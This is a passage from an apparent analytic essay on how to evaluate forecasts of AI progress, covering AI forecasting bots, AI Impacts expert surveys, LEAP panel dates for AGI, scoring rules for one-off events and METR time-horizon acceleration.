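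The Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market, and each would have passed the test if it had been the only entry tested. Dominus estimates that chance alone would have produced about two such results among the entries that were not clearly worse than the market. These two results are more credible than a typical pair of such results, because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis.

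ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, on an index where always saying 50 percent scores 50. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

An ensemble also gains less when its members rely heavily on the same market price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Dominus found correlations above 0.95 in 77 of 531 sets of forecasts. These correlations don't prove copying, because accurate forecasts based on separate evidence will also be close to an accurate market's prices. But if most members of an ensemble do start from the market price, their average will share the market's errors.

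Averaging repeated runs of one model has a similar limit, because it removes only the random differences between runs. If the runs' errors had a correlation of 0.9, ten runs would be equivalent to 1.1 independent forecasts. A mix of different models can do better, as the earlier experiment with Grok 4 suggested.

The forecasting website Metaculus tests teams of AI systems. In its spring 2026 contest, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of 297 questions. Metaculus compared them with the ten AI systems, or bots, that had done best on the other 198. This selection was fair because the bots were chosen using different questions from those used to compare them with people.

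The humans' lead over the bots fell from 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer lead of only 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot in the summer contest, so the bots did relatively better as a team than individually.

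Using a larger team of bots did not improve the forecasts. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots, they finished 12.08 points behind the humans. The many weak bots presumably outweighed the strong ones, although Metaculus had plenty of resolved questions it could use to identify the strong ones.

### AI systems on questions about AI

General forecasting skill has not carried over to questions about AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's advances every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some experts Alexander consulted doubt that forecasting AI poses any special problem. A single run of fast progress could explain several of the misses.

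If the pattern is real, adding AI systems to a human panel would not correct the panel's main error. This would not be surprising, because AI forecasters find much of their evidence in human writing, including other people's forecasts, and often start from historical frequencies (base rates). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers thorough use of base rates their greatest advantage over people. This advantage is smaller when progress is faster than in the period the base rates come from.

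ForecastBench also provides little evidence about forecasts made years ahead. A system can enter the main ranking 50 days after submission, so its early scores come from questions that resolve within weeks. Longer-range forecasts of AI depend on investment, regulation and other choices, so conditional questions are useful, such as how capable AI will be if spending on computing stops growing. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. It is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed, which lets them observe outcomes that would otherwise be hypothetical.

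## Surveys that ask for the year a capability will arrive

The AI forecasts checked so far came due within about four years. People in policy debates more often cite surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will match people, and the dates researchers give are usually decades away. The best-known surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the pooled date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but a second question with almost the same meaning gave 2116.

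### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15 percent. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two of the same conferences. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, they described the topic vaguely in the invitations and offered $50. Fewer than 8 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so most were experts on AI but not on forecasting it.

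The surveys ask when a milestone will be feasible, whether or not anyone builds it. For individual tasks, "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Half the respondents give the number of years until the chance that the milestone is feasible reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half give that chance for each of three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years.

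Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve that shows the chance of arrival by each date. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to these points, a curve with two adjustable parameters, $k$ and $\theta$. They choose the parameters that minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j-F(t_j;k,\theta)\bigr)^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the person's stated chance of arrival within $t_j$ years and $F$ is the fitted curve. They then average all the curves at each date:

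$$\bar F(t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N F_i(t).$$

The headline date is the year in which $\bar F$ reaches 50 percent. If three respondents' curves are at 95, 40 and 15 percent in 2047, the average is 50 percent and the headline date is 2047, even though none of the three curves is at 50 percent that year.

This method averages probabilities rather than quantiles, so the pooled forecast keeps the disagreement between respondents. Averaging the years themselves would not work because some people answer "never", which the analysts enter as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50 percent chance of automating every occupation is therefore 784,000 years.

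In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested how much these choices matter. The gamma curve fits some people's answers badly. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Even so, replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the pooled result. Taking the median of the probabilities instead of the mean made a larger difference, and so did combining the questions about tasks and occupations.

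| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 in the second row is slightly earlier than Grace and colleagues' figure of 2116. The median gives a much narrower range because it ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. Adamczewski prefers the median mainly for convenience and has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The combined forecast also does not show how widely respondents disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of them gave chances from 1 to 60 percent.

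### Similar questions with answers 69 years apart

The first of the two main questions is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so readers can compare the pooled dates over time.

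| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. Yet in all three surveys the 50 percent date for occupations is more than 60 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before answering about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of an occupation that is hard to automate may give a later date. Also,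 only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

The format changes the answers too. The table shows the median raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting.

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

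People asked for a year put a 50 percent chance of "every task" 20 years away. People asked for a probability gave 30 percent at 20 years and did not reach 50 percent until 40 years. After fitting and averaging, the 50 percent date is 17 years away when people name a year and 34 when they name a probability. The headline date of 2047 combines both formats, so a survey that used only one would have reported a different date.

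Grace and colleagues also tried a third approach, which resembles a trend baseline. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extended that rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years from the task question and far from the 93 years from the occupation question. But each projection covers only one research area and assumes steady progress, although 60 percent of respondents said progress had sped up.

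A larger sample can't remove these differences. Everyone who answers a question reads the same wording, so any error the wording causes is shared. With a hundred times as many respondents, the random error in each pooled date would shrink by a factor of ten, but the 69-year gap would remain. The 2023 survey's confidence interval is narrower than the 2022 survey's, but Grace and colleagues point out that this reflects the larger sample, not growing agreement.

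Readers seldom see both dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of them. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both.

### The forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

AI appears to have already reached one long-range milestone, which is solving a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September, although formal validation could take several years. By then AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

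AI Impacts released the results of its fourth survey in the same month. More than 1,000 researchers had answered it in December 2024, and according to Todd, their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In the 2023 version of the question, AI was given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and had to solve any one of them without further human input. That covers more than the prize problems, so the forecast should have been earlier than one for those problems alone. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", the milestone could also count as reached up to a year before anyone published a solution. If the solution holds up and AI produced it without further human input, the forecast was at least 27 years too late.

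Other forecasters expected a solution sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the LEAP panel's first results, reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Across all of the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. The 5 percent chance that Alexander reports from the best human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 covered only the rest of that year.

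These forecasts cover different periods, but they can be compared roughly by assuming that each forecaster's chance of a solution stayed the same from year to year. If $P$ is the chance within $h$ years, the yearly chance is $1-(1-P)^{1/h}$.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Forecast | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
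| LEAP's median expert | 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| Best human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 | 10% |

A constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, but it roughly fits the AI Impacts respondents' pooled forecast for "every task". That forecast reached 10 percent after 4 years and 50 percent after 24, and a constant chance with the same 50 percent date would give 11 percent after 4 years. On this assumption, the 2024 respondents gave about a 4 percent chance of a solution by September 2026. Their forecast therefore left some room for an early solution, although describing it as 27 years off suggests that it left none.

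The later groups probably did better partly because they had seen more progress. They also answered somewhat different questions, since LEAP's included cases where AI only assisted. But no group in the table expected a solution in 2026, which looks like a shared error. Todd, who gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. If most members of a panel shared that belief, its forecast would have been too cautious however many members it had.

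Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the result, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, called the prediction "pure fantasy". But so many people make public predictions about AI that a few were likely to be right by luck.

### What revisions show about a forecaster

A forecaster's changes of mind can be checked long before the outcome is known. Let $p_t$ be the chance that a forecaster gives today for some event by a fixed date, and $p_{t+1}$ the chance the same forecaster will give next year. If the forecaster makes good use of the evidence, then

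$$p_t=\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{t+1}\mid \text{what the forecaster knows today}\,].$$

People who say 50 percent today but expect to say 60 percent next year already have a reason to say 60. The average change they expect must therefore be zero, although rises and falls don't have to be equally likely. For example, a forecaster at 20 percent may see a three-in-four chance of news that would lower the figure to 10 percent and a one-in-four chance of news that would raise it to 50. A fall is more likely, but a rise would be larger, so the average change is still zero.

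The test needs a small adjustment for repeated surveys, because some drift toward later dates is normal. People keep answering only as long as the milestone has not arrived, and each year without it is slight evidence for a later date. Suppose someone in 2023 gives a 50 percent chance that it will arrive by 2047 and assumes a constant yearly chance. If it does not arrive in the next year and there is no other news, their probability of arrival by 2047 should fall to 48.5 percent.

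The "every task" date has instead moved earlier, by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. These are only two revisions, and both would go in the same direction half the time if each direction were equally likely. The "every occupation" date moved 26 years later, then 48 years earlier. Forecasts for individual tasks are also mixed. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year. But the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey have moved later since then.

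The surveys also reached different people each time. This probably explains little of the shift in 2023, since that year's respondents from the two conferences covered in 2022 had very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample. LEAP can track changes in opinion better because it asks the same people the same question. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, it asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most individuals' forecasts barely changed, though about 15 percent of participants raised theirs by more than one level and 11 percent lowered theirs by that much.

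*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that the move toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2039 in 2023 and had moved to 2031 by 2025. But these methods are not independent, because survey respondents and Metaculus users saw the same new AI systems, including ChatGPT. Their revisions may all reflect surprise at those systems.

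A series of moves in one direction is evidence that progress kept exceeding expectations. The forecasters may have been too slow to learn from it, or they may have responded sensibly to several unpredictable surprises. In the first case, a reader should expect the next revision to go the same way. In the second, it is as likely to reverse as to continue. To tell the two apart, researchers need many questions and several rounds of revisions, so they can check whether people who moved a forecast earlier in one round tend to do so again in the next. A reader also can't simply extend the revisions, because if the "every task" date had kept moving 13 years earlier every year, the forecast in 2025 would have been 2021, a year that had already passed.

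### Why early arrivals come to light first

If a survey forecasts that a milestone will arrive around 2054, nobody can show that the forecast was too early until after 2054. Any error found before then will be that the milestone arrived sooner than forecast.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 separate milestones a 50 percent date 30 years away, with a constant chance of arriving each year. After three years, about seven milestones will have arrived, each at least 27 years before its 50 percent date. None of the other 93 can be overdue yet, so a list of the forecaster's misses would contain only those seven, all underestimates of the pace of progress. Suppose instead that the forecaster was far too optimistic, and the true 50 percent date was 60 years away. About three milestones would still arrive in the first three years, and the list would again contain only underestimates.

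A fair test compares the number of arrivals with the number the forecasts implied. In this example, seven arrivals in three years would fit the forecasts, three would suggest the dates were too early, and 20 would be strong evidence they were too late. The test has to include every milestone on the original list. The Millennium Prize result alone can't show whether AI Impacts' respondents generally give dates that are too late, because people noticed that question after it had resolved.

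Questions that ask how high a score will be by a set date have a milder version of the same problem. The best score on a benchmark never falls, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can turn out to be too low as early as May, but nobody can know it was too high until the year is over. This is one reason so many of LEAP's forecasts for 2026 looked too low before the end of the year.

Forecasts whose target dates have all passed give a fairer picture. In the AI Digest survey about 2025, the median forecast was too low for four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly for two of them, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI on all four resolved questions about benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, but were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

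Some predicted AI milestones have also failed to arrive on time. One was the score on SWE-bench Verified that the *AI 2027* scenario predicted for mid-2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo found the scenario too fast overall. Todd judges that leaders of AI companies were mostly somewhat too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2025. That did not happen, but this does not count against the respondents, who had given a 90 percent chance that it wouldn't.

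Forecasts on the resolved AI questions therefore tended to underestimate progress, but these questions are few, their horizons are three years or less, and several depend on the same burst of progress in language models. The AI Impacts surveys will provide a better test by about 2033, because in 2023 respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. By then, enough of the predicted dates will have passed to count late arrivals as well as early ones.

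### LEAP's dates for artificial general intelligence

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists when more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

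The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047. Both dates are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median member of each group considered 80 percent likely.

Without that assumption, the experts' estimated chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent (half of 80 percent). The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which happens around 2057 if the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other.

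The LEAP definition leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost more than a person, so it should be easier to satisfy than AI Impacts' "every task". Yet the LEAP experts' date is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, which was an unconditional forecast made before a further two and a half years of progress. The respondents also differ, since LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers. In addition, LEAP's question depends on when most of a panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which could be years after the first system qualifies.

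## How to score AI forecasts when each outcome comes once

A COVID-19 hub received dozens of new outcomes every week, so one unusual result hardly affected a model's score. AI forecasts resolve a few at a time, and a single event can decide several of them. Scorers therefore have to work out how many independent events decided the forecasts before they rank forecasters.

### How many independent outcomes there are

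The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament are a good example. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent. If the outcomes had nothing to do with each other, the chance of all four happening would be the product,

$$0.093\times0.072\times0.201\times0.023\approx0.000031,$$

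or about 1 in 32,000. But three of the questions were about language models' test scores and the fourth was about a mathematics contest, so one burst of progress could have decided them all. In the extreme case, AI could not have won an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 without also reaching the other three scores. The chance of all four would then be the chance of the gold medal alone, 2.3 percent.

| | Chance if the outcomes were independent | Highest possible chance if one surprise drove them all |
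|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | about 1 in 32,000 | 2.3% (1 in 43) |
| AI experts | about 1 in 500 | 8.6% (1 in 12) |

A forecaster with sound probabilities should almost never see a 1-in-32,000 event, but will see 1-in-43 events now and then. The same four results could therefore be overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI or only moderate evidence. (Both calculations treat the published probabilities as exact, although they summarize many people's answers and may refer to ranges of scores.)

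The truth is probably between these extremes. The formula for the effective number of forecasters also works for outcomes, so asking about more benchmarks in the same year adds little information if their scores are strongly correlated.

Grouping related predictions before averaging them can keep a single development from counting many times. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this when they graded the *AI 2027* scenario, and they consider the grouped results a better guide than the average of the separate predictions.

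### A lasting bias or one surprise

Alexander reports that the best forecasters have underestimated AI every year, but that some experts see no problem. The disagreement is partly about how to count the misses. A well-calibrated forecaster's median is too low half the time. Suppose a biased forecaster's is too low 80 percent of the time. The biased forecaster is then 1.6 times as likely as the calibrated one to be too low on any one question, and 6.6 times as likely to be too low on all of four independent questions ($1.6^4$). But if one surprise caused all four misses, the ratio is still only about 1.6.

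A lasting bias could plausibly come from how forecasters practice. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, suggests that people who practice on short-range questions may learn that things change more slowly than they expect. Assuming slow change works well over a few months but could work badly over ten years. But if this fully explained the bias, the tournament's participants should also have underestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture, and they overestimated both.

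The best way to separate the two explanations is to look at forecasts people made after learning of the surprise. Forecasters who were unlucky once should later err in both directions, while those with a lasting bias should keep forecasting too low. So far the evidence is mixed. Todd reports correcting two mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterward. But in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra deliberately forecast faster growth than the long-run trend, and by March she considered that forecast too low.

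A slowdown would also be informative. Forecasters who had fully adjusted to the faster pace would predict too much progress, while those who habitually expect too little change would look unusually accurate.

### Repeated forecasts from successive start dates

Forecasting the same measure repeatedly gives researchers more outcomes to score. If every quarter a panel forecasts METR task length one, two and four years ahead, researchers can score all the two-year forecasts together, as a hub does with its two-week forecasts.

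Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this design to curves instead of people. For METR's 50 percent task length, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to January 2024 and used each curve to predict later results. It then added the remaining results one at a time, refitting the curves after each. At each step, it calculated the root mean square error for the next result and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon because the data covered too little time for a longer one.

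They also took the logarithm of the task length before fitting, so errors are measured in doublings. Without the logarithm, the latest and largest outcomes would dominate the average.

Benchmark scores, which can't go above 100 percent, need the logarithm of the odds, or logit, instead: $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, forecasting 50 percent when the outcome is 55 is an error of 0.2, while forecasting 94 percent when the outcome is 99 is an error of 1.8. The larger error is reasonable if the last few problems are much harder than the rest. But a handful of faulty questions can also keep a perfect system at 94 percent, and the logit scale magnifies their effect.

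The baseline should extend the past trend, because a no-change forecast is too easy to beat when a measure keeps growing. For a fair comparison, the organizers have to fix the trend rule in advance, including how many years of data it uses. They should also give it prediction intervals based on its own past errors, as the COVID-19 hub did for its no-change baseline.

Choosing the baseline rule after the outcome is known makes the baseline too strong. In Epoch AI's test, the best predictor of METR task length was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. This rule describes what happened well, but nobody could have used it before reasoning models existed, so it would be an unfair baseline for forecasts made in 2023.

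This method produces far fewer independent tests than forecasts. Over three years, a panel that forecasts one year ahead every quarter completes nine forecasts, but only three of their periods don't overlap. A surprise in a single quarter can affect four forecasts. At a horizon of four years, the panel needs 12 years to cover three separate periods. It will have completed 33 forecasts by then, but their scores would contain about as much independent evidence about long-range skill as three.

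### Errors in the measuring scale

Two forecasts that miss by the same number of doublings may not be equally wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a system improved at a constant rate, its time horizon would grow faster within the 2 to 30 minute range, then slow down again. A forecaster who missed by a factor of four within that range made a smaller mistake about AI ability than one who missed by the same factor above it.

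The level of the scale is also uncertain. METR treats its estimate of how long a person needs for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the task lengths by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the task lengths by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings.

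Scoring growth since the start date avoids much of this problem. Let $M_t$ be the measured task length when the panel forecasts and $M_{t+h}$ the length $h$ years later. If the outcome to be scored is

$$g=\log_2\frac{M_{t+h}}{M_t},$$

then any correction that multiplies every task length by the same factor cancels out. A correction that affects long tasks more than short ones does not. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such bias: METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would change the doubling time too.

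### Scoring date forecasts every year

Researchers can score forecasts of when a one-time event will happen before it happens. Each year, they can score the probability a forecaster gave to the event happening that year, assuming it had not happened already. With the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave a probability of $q$ gets $\ln q$ if the event happens that year and $\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better.

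Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance in each of the next three years, and another gives it 10 percent. The event happens in the third year.

| Total score | 2% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| After two years | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| After the event in year three | −3.95 | −2.51 |

The slower forecast is ahead until the event arrives, then falls far behind. This does not make the score improper. If the event comes in year $t$, the yearly scores add up to

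$$\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\ln(1-q_i)+\ln q_t=\ln P(T=t),$$

which is the logarithmic score for the whole date forecast. Forecasters still get their best expected total by stating what they believe.

An early ranking can mislead. Even if 10 percent a year is exactly right, there is an 81 percent chance that the event won't happen in the first two years, and the slower forecaster will more likely than not still be ahead after six.

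The size of the lead is a better guide than the ranking. A reader who started with equal confidence in the two forecasters should give the slower one a weight of 54 percent after two years without the event. Once the event happens in year three, that weight should fall to 19 percent. A panel that followed the current leader would have chosen the wrong forecaster just before the event.

For rare catastrophes, a forecast of zero can score better than an accurate forecast for decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance of happening each year, which takes 50 years on average to arrive. If it first happens in the 50th year, someone who said 2 percent every year has a total Brier penalty of 0.98, barely better than the 1.00 for someone who always said zero. The logarithmic score gives the forecaster who said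 zero an infinite penalty.

Counting arrivals across many milestones shortens the wait for results. But if one advance can bring several milestones at once, there are again fewer independent tests than milestones.

### Near-term questions as stand-ins

A panel can also forecast questions that will resolve soon and are related to the distant event, but such questions are hard to find. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) name slow feedback and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes as two reasons why ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks.

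Let $L$ be the distant event and $S$ the near-term one. A forecaster's probability for $L$ depends on both the chance of $S$ and how strongly the two are connected:

$$P(L)=P(L\mid S)\,P(S)+P(L\mid \text{not }S)\,\bigl(1-P(S)\bigr).$$

For example, $S$ could be an AI system reaching a certain task length by 2028, and $L$ an AI system doing all of a software engineer's work by 2036. Two forecasters each give $S$ a 40 percent chance and $L$ a 30 percent chance. The first would raise $L$ to 45 percent if $S$ happened and lower it to 20 percent if not. The second thinks the task length is nearly irrelevant to $L$, and would raise $L$ only to 33 percent if $S$ happened and lower it only to 28 percent if not. Both get the same score when $S$ resolves, because the score doesn't test their disagreement about how $S$ and $L$ are connected.

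The connection can also weaken over time, as it may be doing for METR task length and practical work. Comparing the same models at an 80 percent success rate, Naam estimates that benchmark-based task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those Google measured. (The ratio of 133 mentioned earlier uses an estimate for the best AI system at the time.) Forecasters could easily correct for a constant ratio, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of the benchmark trend would predict. Even a perfect forecast of the benchmark could therefore become an increasingly inaccurate guide to practical work.

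Tasks that require judgment show a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, works best when a computer can check the answer. Forecasts of AI progress in coding and mathematics may therefore be poor substitutes for forecasts of how well AI will choose a research direction.

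A forecaster with a good record on one subject may not do well on another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical forecasts held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more to AI's future, which would make accuracy on benchmark questions weaker evidence of skill at forecasting it.

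Using several stand-ins reduces dependence on any one of them. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* recommends combining overlapping questions into an index, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, has done. It also warns that this costs more and that forecasters can find nearly identical questions dull. An index would average out the quirks of individual questions, but if every question were about work that computers can check, the index would still leave out work that they can't.

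### Predicting other people's forecasts

Some outcomes are so distant that no useful stand-in exists. For these, the tournament's organizers used reciprocal scoring, which grades participants on how well they predict each other's answers, so they could score a forecast about 2100 as soon as everyone had made those predictions.

The reward depends only on agreement. Suppose a participant reports $x$, the reference group's median turns out to be $m$, and the penalty is $(x-m)^2$. The expected penalty is

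$$\mathbb{E}\,(x-m)^2=(x-\mathbb{E}[m])^2+\operatorname{Var}(m),$$

so the best report is whatever the participant expects the group to say. The participant's own view of the event appears nowhere in the formula. It affects the answer only if the participant thinks that careful people in the other group will reach the same view. That may be a reasonable assumption when everyone can find the relevant facts, but it fails for someone who believes that the whole field is making a mistake.

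A variation is to ask forecasters to predict what a panel will say in a year. This rewards them for anticipating news, and it would work well with an ideal panel, because a forecaster's best prediction of a well-informed future forecast is their own current forecast. It works less well if the panel updates too slowly. Someone who gives a milestone a 60 percent chance, but expects the panel to move only from 20 to 30 percent over the year, should report 30, and the organizers would see a figure half as high as the forecaster's own estimate. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* also points out that each added layer makes such questions more indirect and more work to run.

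Agreement is a particular problem for ensembles because, if every participant aims at the expected median, the combined forecast loses the information that a dissenter had.

### What happens when the pace changes

All of these methods judge forecasts by the past, or by other people's interpretation of it. They therefore become much less reliable if AI progress changes speed, as it appears to have done at least once.

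METR originally estimated that task lengths doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or growth of about 10-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures since 2023: METR task length, its own broad capability index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

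The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers had not been training models for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data, so a change in trend would have been hard to detect. The measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, so it may not have been general.

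The combined trend can also hide what happened at individual companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break in the trend was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this reading, each company roughly doubled its pace once, and the industry's best score followed whichever company was ahead. A forecaster who extends the industry trend is then also predicting, without saying so, which company will lead.

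If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.5, a two-year forecast based on the old trend will be 3.4 doublings too low, or a factor of almost 11. If the pace later fell back, forecasters who had adopted the new trend would be too high by the same amount. Someone who splits the difference, as Todd often did, misses by 1.7 doublings either way. Compared with the old trend, that forecaster looks unskilled if the old pace continues and very skilled if it doesn't. If the two outcomes were equally likely, splitting the difference would be better, with a typical error of 1.7 doublings against 2.4 for the old trend, but a record from only one of the two periods couldn't show this.

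Yearly scores have the same ambiguity. The forecaster who gave the event a 2 percent chance each year gets the same scores whether that estimate was wrong from the beginning or was right for two years, until a new method raised the true chance in the third.

Researchers could score COVID-19 forecasts separately for rising and falling epidemics because 50 states went through several waves. They could sort AI forecasts by whether the pace of progress changed during the forecast period, but it has changed so rarely that each group would contain only one or two independent cases.

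### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

Even whether AI progress has sped up depends on how it is measured. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written at METR with Tom Cunningham, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

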